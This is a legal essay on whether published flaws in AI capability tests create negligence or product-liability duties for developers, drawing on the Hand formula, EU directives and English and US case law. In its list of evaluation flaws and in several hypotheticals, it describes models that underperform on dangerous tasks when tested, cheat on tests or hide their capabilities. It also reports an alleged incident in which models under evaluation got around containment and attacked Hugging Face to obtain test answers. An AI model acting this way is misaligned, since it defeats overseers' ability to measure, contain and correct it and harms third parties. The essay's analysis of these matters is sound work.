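# When a published flaw in AI capability testing becomes a legal duty for every developer

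## Capability tests and the law of negligence

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests on new models and use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Researchers often publish flaws in the tests. Negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness, already has rules for businesses that learn of a danger, or should have learned of it. It is much less clear whether, under those rules, the publication of a flaw in a capability evaluation should oblige every developer to act, and how soon.

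### From a test score to a release

Suppose a developer gives its new model 100 hacking tasks. Under the company's own rule, a model that solves 50 or more must have extra safeguards on top of the ordinary ones, such as a filter on requests for attack code and checks on who may use the model. The model solves 38, so the company releases it with only the ordinary safeguards.

That decision is only as reliable as the score of 38. Perhaps the testers gave the model a single attempt at each task and no tools. A criminal who pays for access can let it try each task twenty times, with a debugger and a search engine, and might get it to solve 61. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, through tools, time, repeated attempts, prompting and further training. The same model can fall below the company's line with weak elicitation and above it with strong elicitation.

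An evaluation flaw is a weakness in a test that makes its result misstate what the model can do. Four kinds come up again and again:

- The answer key is wrong, or the grader (often a program, sometimes another AI model) marks good answers as bad or bad ones as good.
- The elicitation is weak, so the score falls short of what a determined user could get.
- The score is too high because the model cheated, or because its training data contained the test's answers.
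- The model behaves differently when tested, for instance by doing worse on dangerous tasks than it would in ordinary use.

Whether a test score is too low or too high matters for liability. If it is too low, the developer leaves out safeguards that its own rule would have required. A score that is too high is usually a safe mistake, unless the developer uses it as a baseline. If last year's model scored 60 by cheating and caused no trouble, a model that scores 60 without cheating this year will seem no more capable, even though it is.

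Some legal duties already depend partly on capability test scores. The European Union's AI Act puts extra obligations on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model can enter that class through capabilities identified with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", and the Act lists benchmarks among the criteria. The Act also presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, so a test that understated a model's capabilities would not by itself exempt the largest models.

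### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose criminals use the released model to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital sues for negligence. Courts have divided negligence into two to five elements, according to UBC Wiki, but the usual four are duty, breach, causation and harm.

Duty is probably the easiest element of negligence for the hospital to prove. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that everyone in the United States owes a general duty of reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. It also cautions that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for crimes by third parties, even when the manufacturers could foresee the misuse. Since each state has its own tort law, some states might treat AI developers the same way and others might not.

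Breach means that the defendant fell short of the standard of care, which is the conduct the law requires of a reasonable person in its position. Professionals are compared with a reasonable professional, according to the textbook chapter *Negligence Torts*, from VCU Pressbooks. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies this to a "reasonable AI developer", whose superior knowledge raises the level of care that a court will expect. So a company with a hundred evaluation specialists can't defend itself by showing that an ordinary software firm would have missed the problem. Showing that every rival ran the same weak test isn't a complete defence either. American courts have refused to treat common practice as one at least since *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios.

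The hospital must then prove harm and causation, and causation may well be the hardest element to prove in a case about AI. In this sort of negligence claim, harm means physical injury or damage to property. A company can rely on a worthless test for years and owe nothing in negligence if no such harm results. Negligence law can therefore make a developer pay for harm caused by its failure to repair its tests, but it can't order the developer to repair them.

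### The Hand formula

Much of the argument about publication concerns breach, and the best-known yardstick for breach comes from the United States Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. Judge Learned Hand put the problem into algebra. Let B be the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Leaving the precaution out is negligent when

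B < P × L.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Hand treated P as varying with the circumstances, noting that the danger rises when a storm threatens or the harbor is crowded. In weighing the burden of precaution, he wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", so the attendant must be free to go ashore at times.

Invented figures for the hacking test show how the formula works. Suppose a break-in would cost $200 million, and releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards carries a 2% chance of one. Before anyone publishes a flaw in the test, a sensible developer might estimate a 1% chance that the test has missed a dangerous model. P is then 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.0002, and P × L is $40,000. Rerunning the test with better elicitation would cost $300,000, which is more than P × L, so the developer may skip it.

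Now a research group shows that tests of this kind badly understate hacking ability, and the sensible estimate of the chance of a miss rises from 1% to 20%. P becomes 0.004 and P × L becomes $800,000, so the same omission is now negligent. A reasonable developer should now estimate a higher risk even though the model itself is no more dangerous, just as a storm warning changes what a barge owner should do before the wind arrives.

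Three complications follow:

- A second test won't catch everything, so the proper comparison is between B and the *reduction* in expected loss that the precaution buys. If the new test would catch half of the dangerous models that the old one missed, it is worth $400,000 and the developer should run it. If it would catch a quarter, it is worth $200,000 and the developer need not.
- Publication can move B as well as P. A paper that comes with a corrected answer key or working test code makes the remedy cheap. A paper that exposes a flaw nobody knows how to fix raises P and leaves the developer with blunter precautions, such as adding the safeguards anyway or delaying the release.
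- When L is enormous, publication matters less. With a loss of $100 billion and the original P of 0.0002, the expected loss is already $20 million, and a careful developer would have paid for the better test before anyone wrote a paper about it.

For the largest harms, the formula's result depends almost entirely on a tiny probability that nobody can measure well. The threat of damages is also a weaker deterrent in these cases because, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe, a company can't pay out more than it has. Juries are unlikely to do the arithmetic anyway. The formula is most useful for showing which facts the two sides will dispute.

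### What the developer knew, and what it should have known

The jump from 1% to 20% assumes that the developer knew of the paper, or that a court will treat the developer as having known. Lawyers call the first actual knowledge and the second constructive knowledge, which applies when the defendant ought to have known. The ordinary rule for businesses covers both. *Elements of a Negligence Claim* (James, 2020), an outline for Oregon's legislature, describes a duty to protect customers against dangers that the business "knows or should have known" about.

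A developer has actual knowledge of the flaw if its evaluation team discussed the paper. Even if its staff never opened the paper, it may still have constructive knowledge if a reasonable developer would have had someone reading that literature. Without the doctrine of constructive knowledge, a company could avoid the duty by not reading the research.

There are also degrees of fault. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), a paper on what it means for a corporation to know something, distinguishes negligence, a systemic failure to maintain a reasonable standard, from recklessness, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. It defines wilful blindness as deliberately avoiding a process that would reveal the truth. A company that missed a published flaw because it never assigned anyone to follow evaluation research looks negligent. One that read the paper, believed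 it and still released the model relying on the old score looks reckless. A manager who tells the team to stop reading such papers, so that nobody can later say the company knew, seems wilfully blind.

Litigants are already arguing about what AI companies knew or could have known, though not yet about published flaws in capability tests. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University on the ground that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence concerns one user's intentions, and it would be harder to use against a published flaw in the company's own tests, which any competitor, regulator or plaintiff's lawyer can find.

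### Liability without fault

All of this assumes that liability depends on fault. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe two routes by which AI developers might face strict liability. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, but they seldom add to the list. Product liability is the likelier route, although some of its rules are strict and others are close to negligence, and the mix varies by state. It also requires a court to treat the AI system as a product, and in 2024 courts usually did not treat software on its own as one.

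The law may be changing. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that in *Nazario v. ByteDance*, a New York trial court let product-liability and negligence claims about an algorithm's design survive a motion to dismiss, which means only that the case may continue. Florida has hedged by pleading both negligence and strict liability in its suit against OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

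Under pure strict liability, the date of a paper on evaluation flaws would hardly matter, because the developer would owe compensation whether or not the paper had been published. The date does matter where the law allows a state-of-the-art defence, under which a producer escapes liability by showing that existing knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A paper that had already described the flaw would be among the strongest evidence against this defence.

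### Three meanings of "legal duty"

People who say a published flaw should "become a legal duty" can mean different things, so they often misunderstand each other when they argue.

Courts can already treat a published flaw in a capability test as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do, which is the mildest way publication could affect a developer's legal duty. They consider expert scientific opinion and give weight to industry standards that no legislature has enacted. Kierans and colleagues therefore argue that voluntary frameworks already carry legal force through tort law. A developer that ignored the paper could still tell the jury that the finding was poorly supported, that it didn't apply to its own test, or that the fix cost too much.

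Under a much stronger version, publication sets the standard of care, so a developer that fails to respond is in breach and can no longer make those arguments. American law has something similar for statutes. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, which the textbook publisher Lumen Learning describes as common to all US state courts, a defendant is negligent if it violates a minimum standard that a legislature set to protect a group of people and thereby harms one of them. A research paper doesn't have a statute's authority, since its author isn't accountable to voters and may be wrong. A court or legislature that wanted papers to have this effect would have to make a new rule and find some way to sort good papers from bad.

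Finally, an agency could require by regulation that developers reply to credible findings within, say, 60 days, and fine those that don't, without waiting for anyone to get hurt. Such a rule would also indirectly affect negligence cases. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges treat a breach of safety rules as powerful evidence of negligence, and that a defendant typically needs to have complied, though compliance alone is not sufficient.

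### The courts up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a developer was negligent in relying on a flawed capability evaluation. Several pending cases involve related issues.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the closest case. The state alleges that in July 2026 about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that the models were undergoing cybersecurity evaluations and got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a test. So an attempt to cheat on an evaluation did harm directly, before any score had informed a release. In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined a similar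 case, in which a model writes a computer worm during capability testing and the worm escapes the test environment.

The state describes OpenAI's conduct in the language of fault. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of "knowingly" developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports the office's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". But the claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence, and they depend on containment, monitoring and candour, so a judge could decide the whole case without considering whether any test score was accurate.

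The other suits are less relevant. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also for unfair competition (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reviews 13 complaints from two days in October, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. They raise insufficient testing before release as a supporting charge, and Iowa has a separate count on how the company tested autonomous agents.

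A ruling on the point may be slow to come. Most viable tort claims settle before judgment, and those that don't can take years. The chatbot company Character.AI has already settled, as Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, notes. For now, anyone who wants to say what a published evaluation flaw requires of a developer has to reason from older cases about other industries, and that reasoning can lead to at least five answers:

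- Publication binds every developer at once, because a careful developer would already be watching for such findings.
- Publication starts a clock, and the duty begins once developers have had reasonable time to learn of the flaw and act on it.
- The duty begins when the industry adopts the fix, since until then nobody can say that reasonable developers use it.
- The duty begins when a public authority declares the flaw to be real and sets a deadline for dealing with it.
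- The law should first protect the people and companies that look for flaws, because a duty triggered by discovery could give them a reason to stop looking.

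## The view that publication binds every developer at once

On this view, every developer's duty begins on the day a paper describing the flaw appears. A company that never opened the paper has the same duty as one that discussed it for a week.

The case for this view is stronger than it may sound. A developer that knows its test misses dangerous models, and still trusts the test, has chosen to risk other people's safety. Once a flaw is published, any developer that looks can learn of it. If a full-time specialist to follow evaluation research costs $300,000 a year, that is 0.15% of the $200 million break-in imagined earlier. AI developers also sell systems that can read and summarise thousands of papers, so they can't easily argue that there is too much to read. And they are experts, from whom courts expect more than from an ordinary firm.

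Another argument is that a single date removes an incentive to stay uninformed. If each company's duty began only when it actually learned of the flaw, the company whose staff paid the least attention to new research would have the lightest duties. A single date also means that courts don't have to determine when each company learned of the flaw.

Nobody seems to defend the pure form of this view, in which any publication, right or wrong, would oblige every developer to repair its tests the same day. English negligence law is more lenient. It has excused a doctor who missed a recent article (*Crawford v Charing Cross Hospital*) and allowed employers time to act on new findings (*Baker v Quantum Clothing*). Judges in product liability cases, where fault isn't the issue, come closest to the view. Mr Justice Burton probably came closest of all in *A and Others v The National Blood Authority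 and Others* (High Court, 2001). He held that once information about a defect is accessible, a producer that keeps supplying the product does so at its own risk.

### What somebody could have discovered

European product liability law goes back to a 1985 directive. The directive requires an injured person to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Article 7(e) gave producers the development risks defence, the European form of the state-of-the-art defence. This defence depended on the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when the producer put the product into circulation.

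In an AI case the defect, if there is one, lies in the model and not in the test. The model might, for example, help a stranger break into a hospital's network. The customer never receives the test, and a badly tested model can still be safe. A published flaw in the test matters because it shows that somebody could have discovered the defect. The imaginary model scored 38 with one attempt at each hacking task and might have scored 61 with twenty. If a paper had already shown that single attempts understate hacking ability, the developer would struggle to prove that nobody could have found out what its model could do.

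The leading case on whose knowledge counts is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). Britain had worded the defence around what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The European Commission objected that this turned strict liability back into negligence, since a company could escape by showing that it took the usual precautions of its trade. In paragraphs 26 to 29 the Court set out how the defence works:

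- The yardstick is scientific and technical knowledge at its most advanced, whatever the practices and safety standards of the industry.
- The law presumes that the producer had this knowledge. What it actually knew is beside the point.
- The knowledge must have been accessible when the producer put the product into circulation.
- The producer has to prove that this knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

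The Commission lost anyway. The British statute required judges to read it consistently with the directive, and the Commission couldn't point to a single British ruling that conflicted with the directive. But the interpretation remained valid after the lawsuit, and it hurts a developer whose best argument is that every other laboratory ran the same weak test. That argument carries no weight under Article 7(e), although it is at least evidence in American negligence law.

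The Court admitted that "accessible" would be hard to interpret and left the problem to national judges. Most of the guidance comes from Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court on the case and whose opinion the High Court of Justice later quoted at length. He thought one researcher's warning that a product may be dangerous could be enough to make the risk foreseeable to the manufacturer, even if the rest of the field disagrees, because isolated opinions sometimes turn out to be right.

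His limit was that the information must have had a realistic chance of reaching people. He compared a study by an American university researcher in an international English-language journal with similar research by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a local journal that never leaves the region. He thought it would be unreasonable to hold a European manufacturer liable because the "brilliant Asian researcher" had found the defect. Under this test, where a paper appeared matters far more than how many scientists agree with it.

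An English-language paper on a public preprint server is plainly accessible from the day it is posted. The Manchurian journal would probably be accessible now too, if it were online, since machine translation is free and good. Burton suggested a more durable version of the exception, in which "Manchuria" means something like unpublished research kept inside a company's own laboratory. That version fits AI rather well. If one developer discovers that a standard hacking test is broken and tells nobody, its rivals can still use the defence. It is hard to imagine a court letting the discoverer use it, and in negligence the discovery would count as actual knowledge.

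### Infected blood

The claimants in the High Court of Justice case were 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products after 1 March 1988. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but most patients did not. The blood service had no way of telling which bags were infected, and it didn't begin routine screening until September 1991. The first screening test caught about 90% of donations infected with the most common strain, but only about 30% of those infected with other strains.

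Both sides agreed that the general risk was known, but they disagreed about what had to be undiscoverable for the defence to apply. The blood service argued that it was the infection in the particular bag, which no available knowledge could have revealed, while the claimants argued that it was the existence of the problem in blood generally. Burton sided with the claimants. He reasoned that the defence protected producers against the unknown, and that it would make no sense to extend it to a known danger just because the producer couldn't say which item carried it. He held to this even though the blood service had to keep supplying hospitals.

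Suppose a paper shows that some models recognise when they are being tested and hide what they can do, and that there is no reliable way to catch a particular model doing this. On Burton's reasoning, the developer loses the defence as soon as the paper is accessible, even though it can't tell whether its own model is affected. This wouldn't require the developer to do the impossible, because it could release the model and pay for any damage that a defect caused, buy insurance, or wait, an option that a blood service doesn't have.

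This makes immediate liability much easier to accept than an immediate duty to repair. In negligence, the developer would be liable only if it had failed to take a precaution that was worth its cost. Under product liability, it bears the loss whether or not it failed to take such a precaution.

Burton reviewed decisions from courts elsewhere, which had divided on known but undetectable defects. Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the defence to the maker of a mineral-water bottle that exploded because of an undetectable crack, since people had long known that such bottles could explode. An Amsterdam court heard the case of Scholten, a patient who received blood donated so soon after the donor's HIV infection that the ordinary test could not detect the virus. It found the blood defective but allowed the defence, because a newer test that might have caught the virus was not yet practical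 for screening. An Australian court also ruled for the producer, over hepatitis A in oysters, although the Australian statute refers more clearly to the defect in the particular goods.

Burton doubted that anyone had put the general-or-particular question to the Dutch judge. He may be right, but the Amsterdam result is defensible. It makes liability depend on what a producer could have done with the knowledge, which most people would want to know before blaming someone. Burton answered that liability without fault isn't about blame. His reading seems to fit the directive's purpose better, but he was a first-instance judge in a country that has since left the EU, and courts in Amsterdam or Vienna don't have to follow him.

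For AI, the more awkward question is how generally to describe the risk. A claimant's lawyer will say that everyone has known for years that capability tests can understate what models can do. If that is the "known risk", the defence was unavailable long before any particular paper appeared, and the paper's date is irrelevant. A developer will describe the risk much more narrowly, for example as the risk that single-attempt tests miss models which can break into hospital networks. Burton called the existence of the defect "clearly generic", which helps the claimant, but that case concerned one identified virus in one product, hepatitis C in blood, whereas hidden capabilities involve many different problems. The view that publication binds developers makes sense only if courts define the risk fairly narrowly.

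Later English judges have criticised part of Burton's ruling. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), where the steel stem of an artificial hip had broken, Mr Justice Hickinbottom rejected Burton's view that a court deciding whether a product is defective must ignore whether the producer could have avoided the risk. Mrs Justice Andrews took the same, more flexible approach in *Gee v DePuy* (2018), a group claim over metal-on-metal hips. The claimants lost both cases because they failed to prove a defect, and neither case was decided on the development risks defence. Still, the criticism means that an English defendant who can't use that defence, because the flaw was public, can argue that the model was not defective in the first place, since nobody could have made it safer at an acceptable cost.

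### The directive that applies from 9 December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) will soon replace the 1985 directive. The original text covered products that reached the market after 9 December 2026. A correction published in May changed this to "after 8 December", which closed a one-day gap between the old law and the new. Models already on the market stay under the old rules, although the preamble treats a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, as a new release.

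Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles an old argument over whether software is a product by listing it as one. The preamble adds that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, and that software is a product even when customers use it through the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt when nobody supplies it commercially.

For published flaws, the biggest change to the defence is the period it covers. Under the 1985 directive, only knowledge available at release counted. Under Article 11(1)(e), knowledge that becomes available while the product is within the manufacturer's control also counts, and that control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Suppose a developer releases a model on 15 December 2026, a paper exposes the weakness of its hacking test in March, and criminals use the model in June. The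 paper would have come too late to matter under the old law, but it probably defeats the defence under the new one because the developer could still have changed the model or its filters in March.

The "probably" is needed because the article refers to knowledge at the time of release *or* during the period of control, so a developer might argue that ignorance on release day is enough. The European Union's preamble doesn't resolve this, since recital 52 mentions only the period of control while recital 59 repeats the article's "or". The developer's reading would make the words about control pointless, since a defect that nobody could discover later was undiscoverable on release day too. But the text doesn't rule out that reading, and courts will have to decide.

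A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release. Article 11(2) removes that defence if the cause was software within the manufacturer's control or a lack of updates necessary to maintain safety. Like negligence law, the directive does not itself oblige anyone to repair a product by supplying updates, as its preamble makes clear.

Other provisions help claimants in ways that matter for AI:

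- Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The example in the preamble is someone exploiting a security hole in a product.
- Under Article 9, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, which could include test logs and internal discussion of a published flaw. If the defendant fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective.
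- Under Article 10, where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The manufacturer can still rebut the presumption.

The claimant must still argue that a model which helps criminals is defective. The preamble covers foreseeable misuse, but its examples are inattentive machine operators and children, who are very different from a gang breaking into a network.

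Article 6 of the European Union's directive also limits compensation to natural persons, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes professional data and property used exclusively for professional purposes. The hospital in the running example could therefore recover nothing under this law for its wrecked network, but a patient injured because the network was down could bring a claim. Financial loss on its own doesn't count either, a limit that ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses for companies selling AI agents. Within these limits, member states may not cap the amount of compensation.

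#### Which countries keep the defence

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many of those are late. In August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft legislation and twelve with no published draft. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's parliament had no government bill before it five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

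Countries may also exclude the development risks defence, within limits. Under Article 18, a state that already excludes it may continue to do so if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state that wants a new exclusion must confine it to specific categories of product and justify it in the public interest. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that have chosen to keep the defence, including Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark. Finland's draft leaves it out, as Finnish law always has. Luxembourg excluded it under the old directive and had given no public indication of its plans by August.

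So the date of a paper could decide a case in Berlin but be irrelevant to the same case in Helsinki. A government could try to use Article 18 to make developers liable for undiscoverable defects in frontier AI alone, but none of the drafts these law firms describe does so. The United Kingdom will also be split. Northern Ireland is due to adopt the new rules, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), while the 1987 Act continues in the rest of the country.

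### Asbestos and the American cases

American courts worked out the expert part of this view in asbestos litigation. Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation from 1936 to 1969 and developed asbestosis and then mesothelioma. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products* (1973), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit upheld a verdict against the manufacturers for failing to warn him. It held a manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert. The manufacturer must keep up with scientific discoveries and is presumed to know what they reveal. It must also test its own product in proportion to the danger and can't wait for others to identify the risks.

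That duty to test is a reason not to treat publication as the starting point. If a competent evaluation team should have noticed that single-attempt tests were misleading, the developer's duty began before any outsider reported the flaw. Under *Borel*'s reasoning, the publication date is closer to the last day a developer, as an expert, can plead ignorance than to the day its duty begins.

New Jersey then went further than the publication view. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products* (1982), the state's supreme court refused to let asbestos companies argue that the danger had been undiscoverable when they sold the product. The court wanted to spread the cost of injuries, encourage safety research, and spare juries the hopeless task of deciding what science could have discovered in a given year. The answer depends partly on how much the industry had spent looking for dangers, so an industry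 that looked less would have a better defence. The same problem arises in AI evaluation, where developers pay for much of the research that might reflect badly on them.

Two years later, the same court retreated in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about an antibiotic that had discoloured a child's teeth. It confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances and held that a drug company is responsible for what it knew or should have known from information that was reasonably available or obtainable. But it made the company prove that the information was not available, reasoning that the company is the expert. It also recognised that knowledge acquired after the sale can create a duty to warn.

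California took a similar position in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), another asbestos case. A manufacturer is strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk that was "known or knowable" in light of the "generally recognized and prevailing best scientific and medical knowledge available". Under Tesauro's isolated-opinion test, one paper that most evaluation researchers reject might defeat the defence in Europe, but in California the developer could answer that the finding was neither generally recognised nor prevailing. The developer could say the same of a new and correct paper until other researchers accepted it, so in California the duty to warn could begin months after publication.

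These American cases are also an imperfect match because they are about warnings. Borel could have worn a respirator if someone had told him about the dust. But a warning in a model's documentation doesn't help a hospital that never bought the model, and it might help criminals who use the model. The cases are better evidence of what courts expect a manufacturer to know than of what they would want an AI developer to do with that knowledge.

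### Wrong papers and obscure ones

Published findings are sometimes wrong, and a rule that binds every developer at once has to account for that. Product liability law does this surprisingly well. If a paper wrongly reports that a hacking test misses dangerous models, that doesn't make any model defective. With no defect and no damage, there is no claim, so a developer loses nothing by ignoring the paper. Tesauro's willingness to count an isolated opinion is much less alarming because the opinion only removes a defence, and the claimant still has to show that the product was defective.

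A duty to act on every paper would be another matter, because the developer has to spend the money before anyone knows who is right. In the earlier example, rerunning the test with better elicitation cost $300,000. If the paper is right, the chance of a missed dangerous model is 20%, and a rerun that catches half of such models saves an expected $400,000. If the paper is wrong, the chance stays at 1% and the rerun saves $20,000. Let r be the probability that the paper is right. The rerun is worth doing when

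400,000r + 20,000(1 − r) > 300,000,

which means that r must be above about 0.74. A developer that was only 50% confident in the paper would be right to skip the full rerun, and a rule that made it pay regardless would waste money that could have gone into other safety work. It would also hand companies a cheap way to burden their rivals, by publishing doubtful criticisms of their tests.

The sensible response to a doubtful paper is to check it. Repeating the experiment on ten tasks might cost $10,000 and settle most of the question. At that price, an immediate duty to read and investigate credible papers is easy to defend, even if many of them turn out to be wrong. Requiring developers to rebuild the test immediately is harder to defend unless the evidence is already strong or the potential loss is enormous.

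Product liability is harder to apply to obscure publications. The flaw might be described in the appendix of a doctoral thesis or in a pseudonymous comment on a code repository, both of which anyone can open. Tesauro's test of realistic opportunities to circulate would presumably still exclude some of these publications, but AI search keeps reducing the number it excludes. In a few years, the test may exclude little beyond what companies keep secret, and a developer would then be accountable for almost every flaw that anyone had posted anywhere.

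Large developers could probably cope with a duty that binds them as soon as a flaw is published, but it is a heavy burden for a six-person company that adapts someone else's model for hospitals. The European test makes no allowance for size. The new directive lets a manufacturer that builds in a small firm's software agree not to recover compensation from the firm, but the firm remains fully liable to the injured person.

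A duty that binds every developer at publication also gives them no time to read the paper first. A paper might appear at nine in the morning, and a developer that finished testing the week before might release its model at noon. If the model is defective and someone gets hurt, making the developer pay is defensible, since it profits from the release and can insure. It is much harder to justify calling the developer careless for not having read the paper in those three hours.

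## The view that developers get time to learn and act

On this view, a developer is not careless if it releases a model three hours after a paper exposes a flaw in its test. To decide when the duty began, a court would first fix the date of knowledge, here the date by which a reasonable developer would have learned of the flaw. It would then add a response period, the time a reasonable developer would need to put precautions in place. Suppose the paper appears on 1 March, a reasonable developer would have learned of the flaw by 1 April, and rerunning the test properly takes two months. The duty would then begin on 1 June. A release on 2 June that still relies on the old score would probably be careless, even if nobody at the company had read the paper.

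English judges have considered the time needed to learn of a risk and to act on it in cases about operating theatres and noisy factories. None of those cases concerns AI, so applying them to developers takes some guesswork.

### One article, a textbook and hindsight

In *Crawford v Charing Cross Hospital* (1953), an anaesthetist had kept a patient's arm in a position that damaged its nerves. He had missed an article in *The Lancet*, published about six months earlier, warning that this position could cause this injury. The Court of Appeal held that he wasn't negligent, because a doctor can't read every article in the medical press. But it added that ignoring a series of warnings could well be evidence of negligence.

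Nobody can say how many articles make a series. For a flaw in a hacking test, one preprint from a small group probably wouldn't be enough, but four groups repeating the result probably would.

The following year, in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal dealt with a danger that hardly anyone had recognised. Two men had minor operations at a Chesterfield hospital in October 1947, and the spinal anaesthetic left both paralysed from the waist down. The hospital stored its glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, so the needle wouldn't pick up germs from the glass. Phenol had seeped into two ampoules through invisible cracks. The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, knew how dangerous phenol was in the spine and had checked each ampoule for cracks, but he didn't know that cracks could be invisible. Dyeing the phenol a deep colour would have revealed the leak, and Lord Justice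 Somervell noted that this would have required only "the speaking of a sentence" from the doctor.

Under the Hand formula, the burden of precaution was almost nothing and the loss was two ruined lives. The men still lost their case, because the formula uses the probability of harm that a competent anaesthetist would have estimated in 1947, which was close to zero. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". But a leading textbook published in 1951 included a warning never to keep ampoules in alcohol or spirit, and he thought that a hospital which carried on after that could hardly complain if a court found it negligent. So one publication can set the date from which practitioners are expected to know of a danger, provided that every competent practitioner would know the publication. In AI, a warning in the documentation of a widely used test is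 closer to that textbook than a new preprint is.

Denning seems to have been wrong to believe that the accident first revealed the danger. Newdick (1988), in *The Development Risk Defence of the Consumer Protection Act 1987*, notes that two American publications had advised guarding against invisible cracks the year before the accident, and that at least one research laboratory was already doing so. He asks whether a producer that had to prove the danger undiscoverable could have won on those facts. Under the European accessibility test it probably couldn't. Dr Graham could win in negligence because the ordinary British anaesthetist hadn't seen the publications.

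### The test in Stokes

English courts still use the test that Mr Justice Swanwick set out in *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), usually called *Stokes v GKN*. The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited and others* (2011) quotes it at length. It has five parts:

- The standard is the conduct of a reasonable and prudent employer who takes "positive thought" for his workers' safety, in the light of what he knows or ought to know.
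- He may follow a recognised general practice that has run for a substantial period without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows that it is "clearly bad".
- Where knowledge is still developing, he must make a reasonable effort to keep up and must act on what he learns without undue delay.
- If he knows more than the average employer about the risks, he may have to take more than the average precautions.
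- He must weigh the likelihood and seriousness of an injury against the effectiveness, cost and inconvenience of the precautions.

The last part roughly restates Hand's formula in words. The phrase "ought to know" in the first part includes constructive knowledge, already an old idea. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the foundation of modern British negligence law, Lord Macmillan quoted another judge's view that a supplier who carelessly fails to use his means of knowledge is "in precisely the same position as the person who knows".

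An AI developer would get little help from the permission to follow settled practice. Most capability tests are only a few years old, which is hardly a substantial period. It is also difficult to show that a test has been used without mishap, because when criminals misuse a model, outsiders can rarely tell whether a bad test contributed to its release. The duty to keep abreast of developing knowledge suits AI evaluation much better.

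A developer also cannot assume that a popular test is sound. Newdick describes a case in which the sports car maker TVR used Ford engines with a carburettor that Ford had relied on for about twelve years. The carburettor caused a fire, and TVR argued that it had reasonably relied on a reputable supplier. The Court of Appeal held that TVR should have run its own tests, since avoiding a substantial risk would have cost little. A developer that uses a well-known hacking test without checking whether single attempts understate its own model's ability could expect a similar ruling.

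### Ploughing a lone furrow

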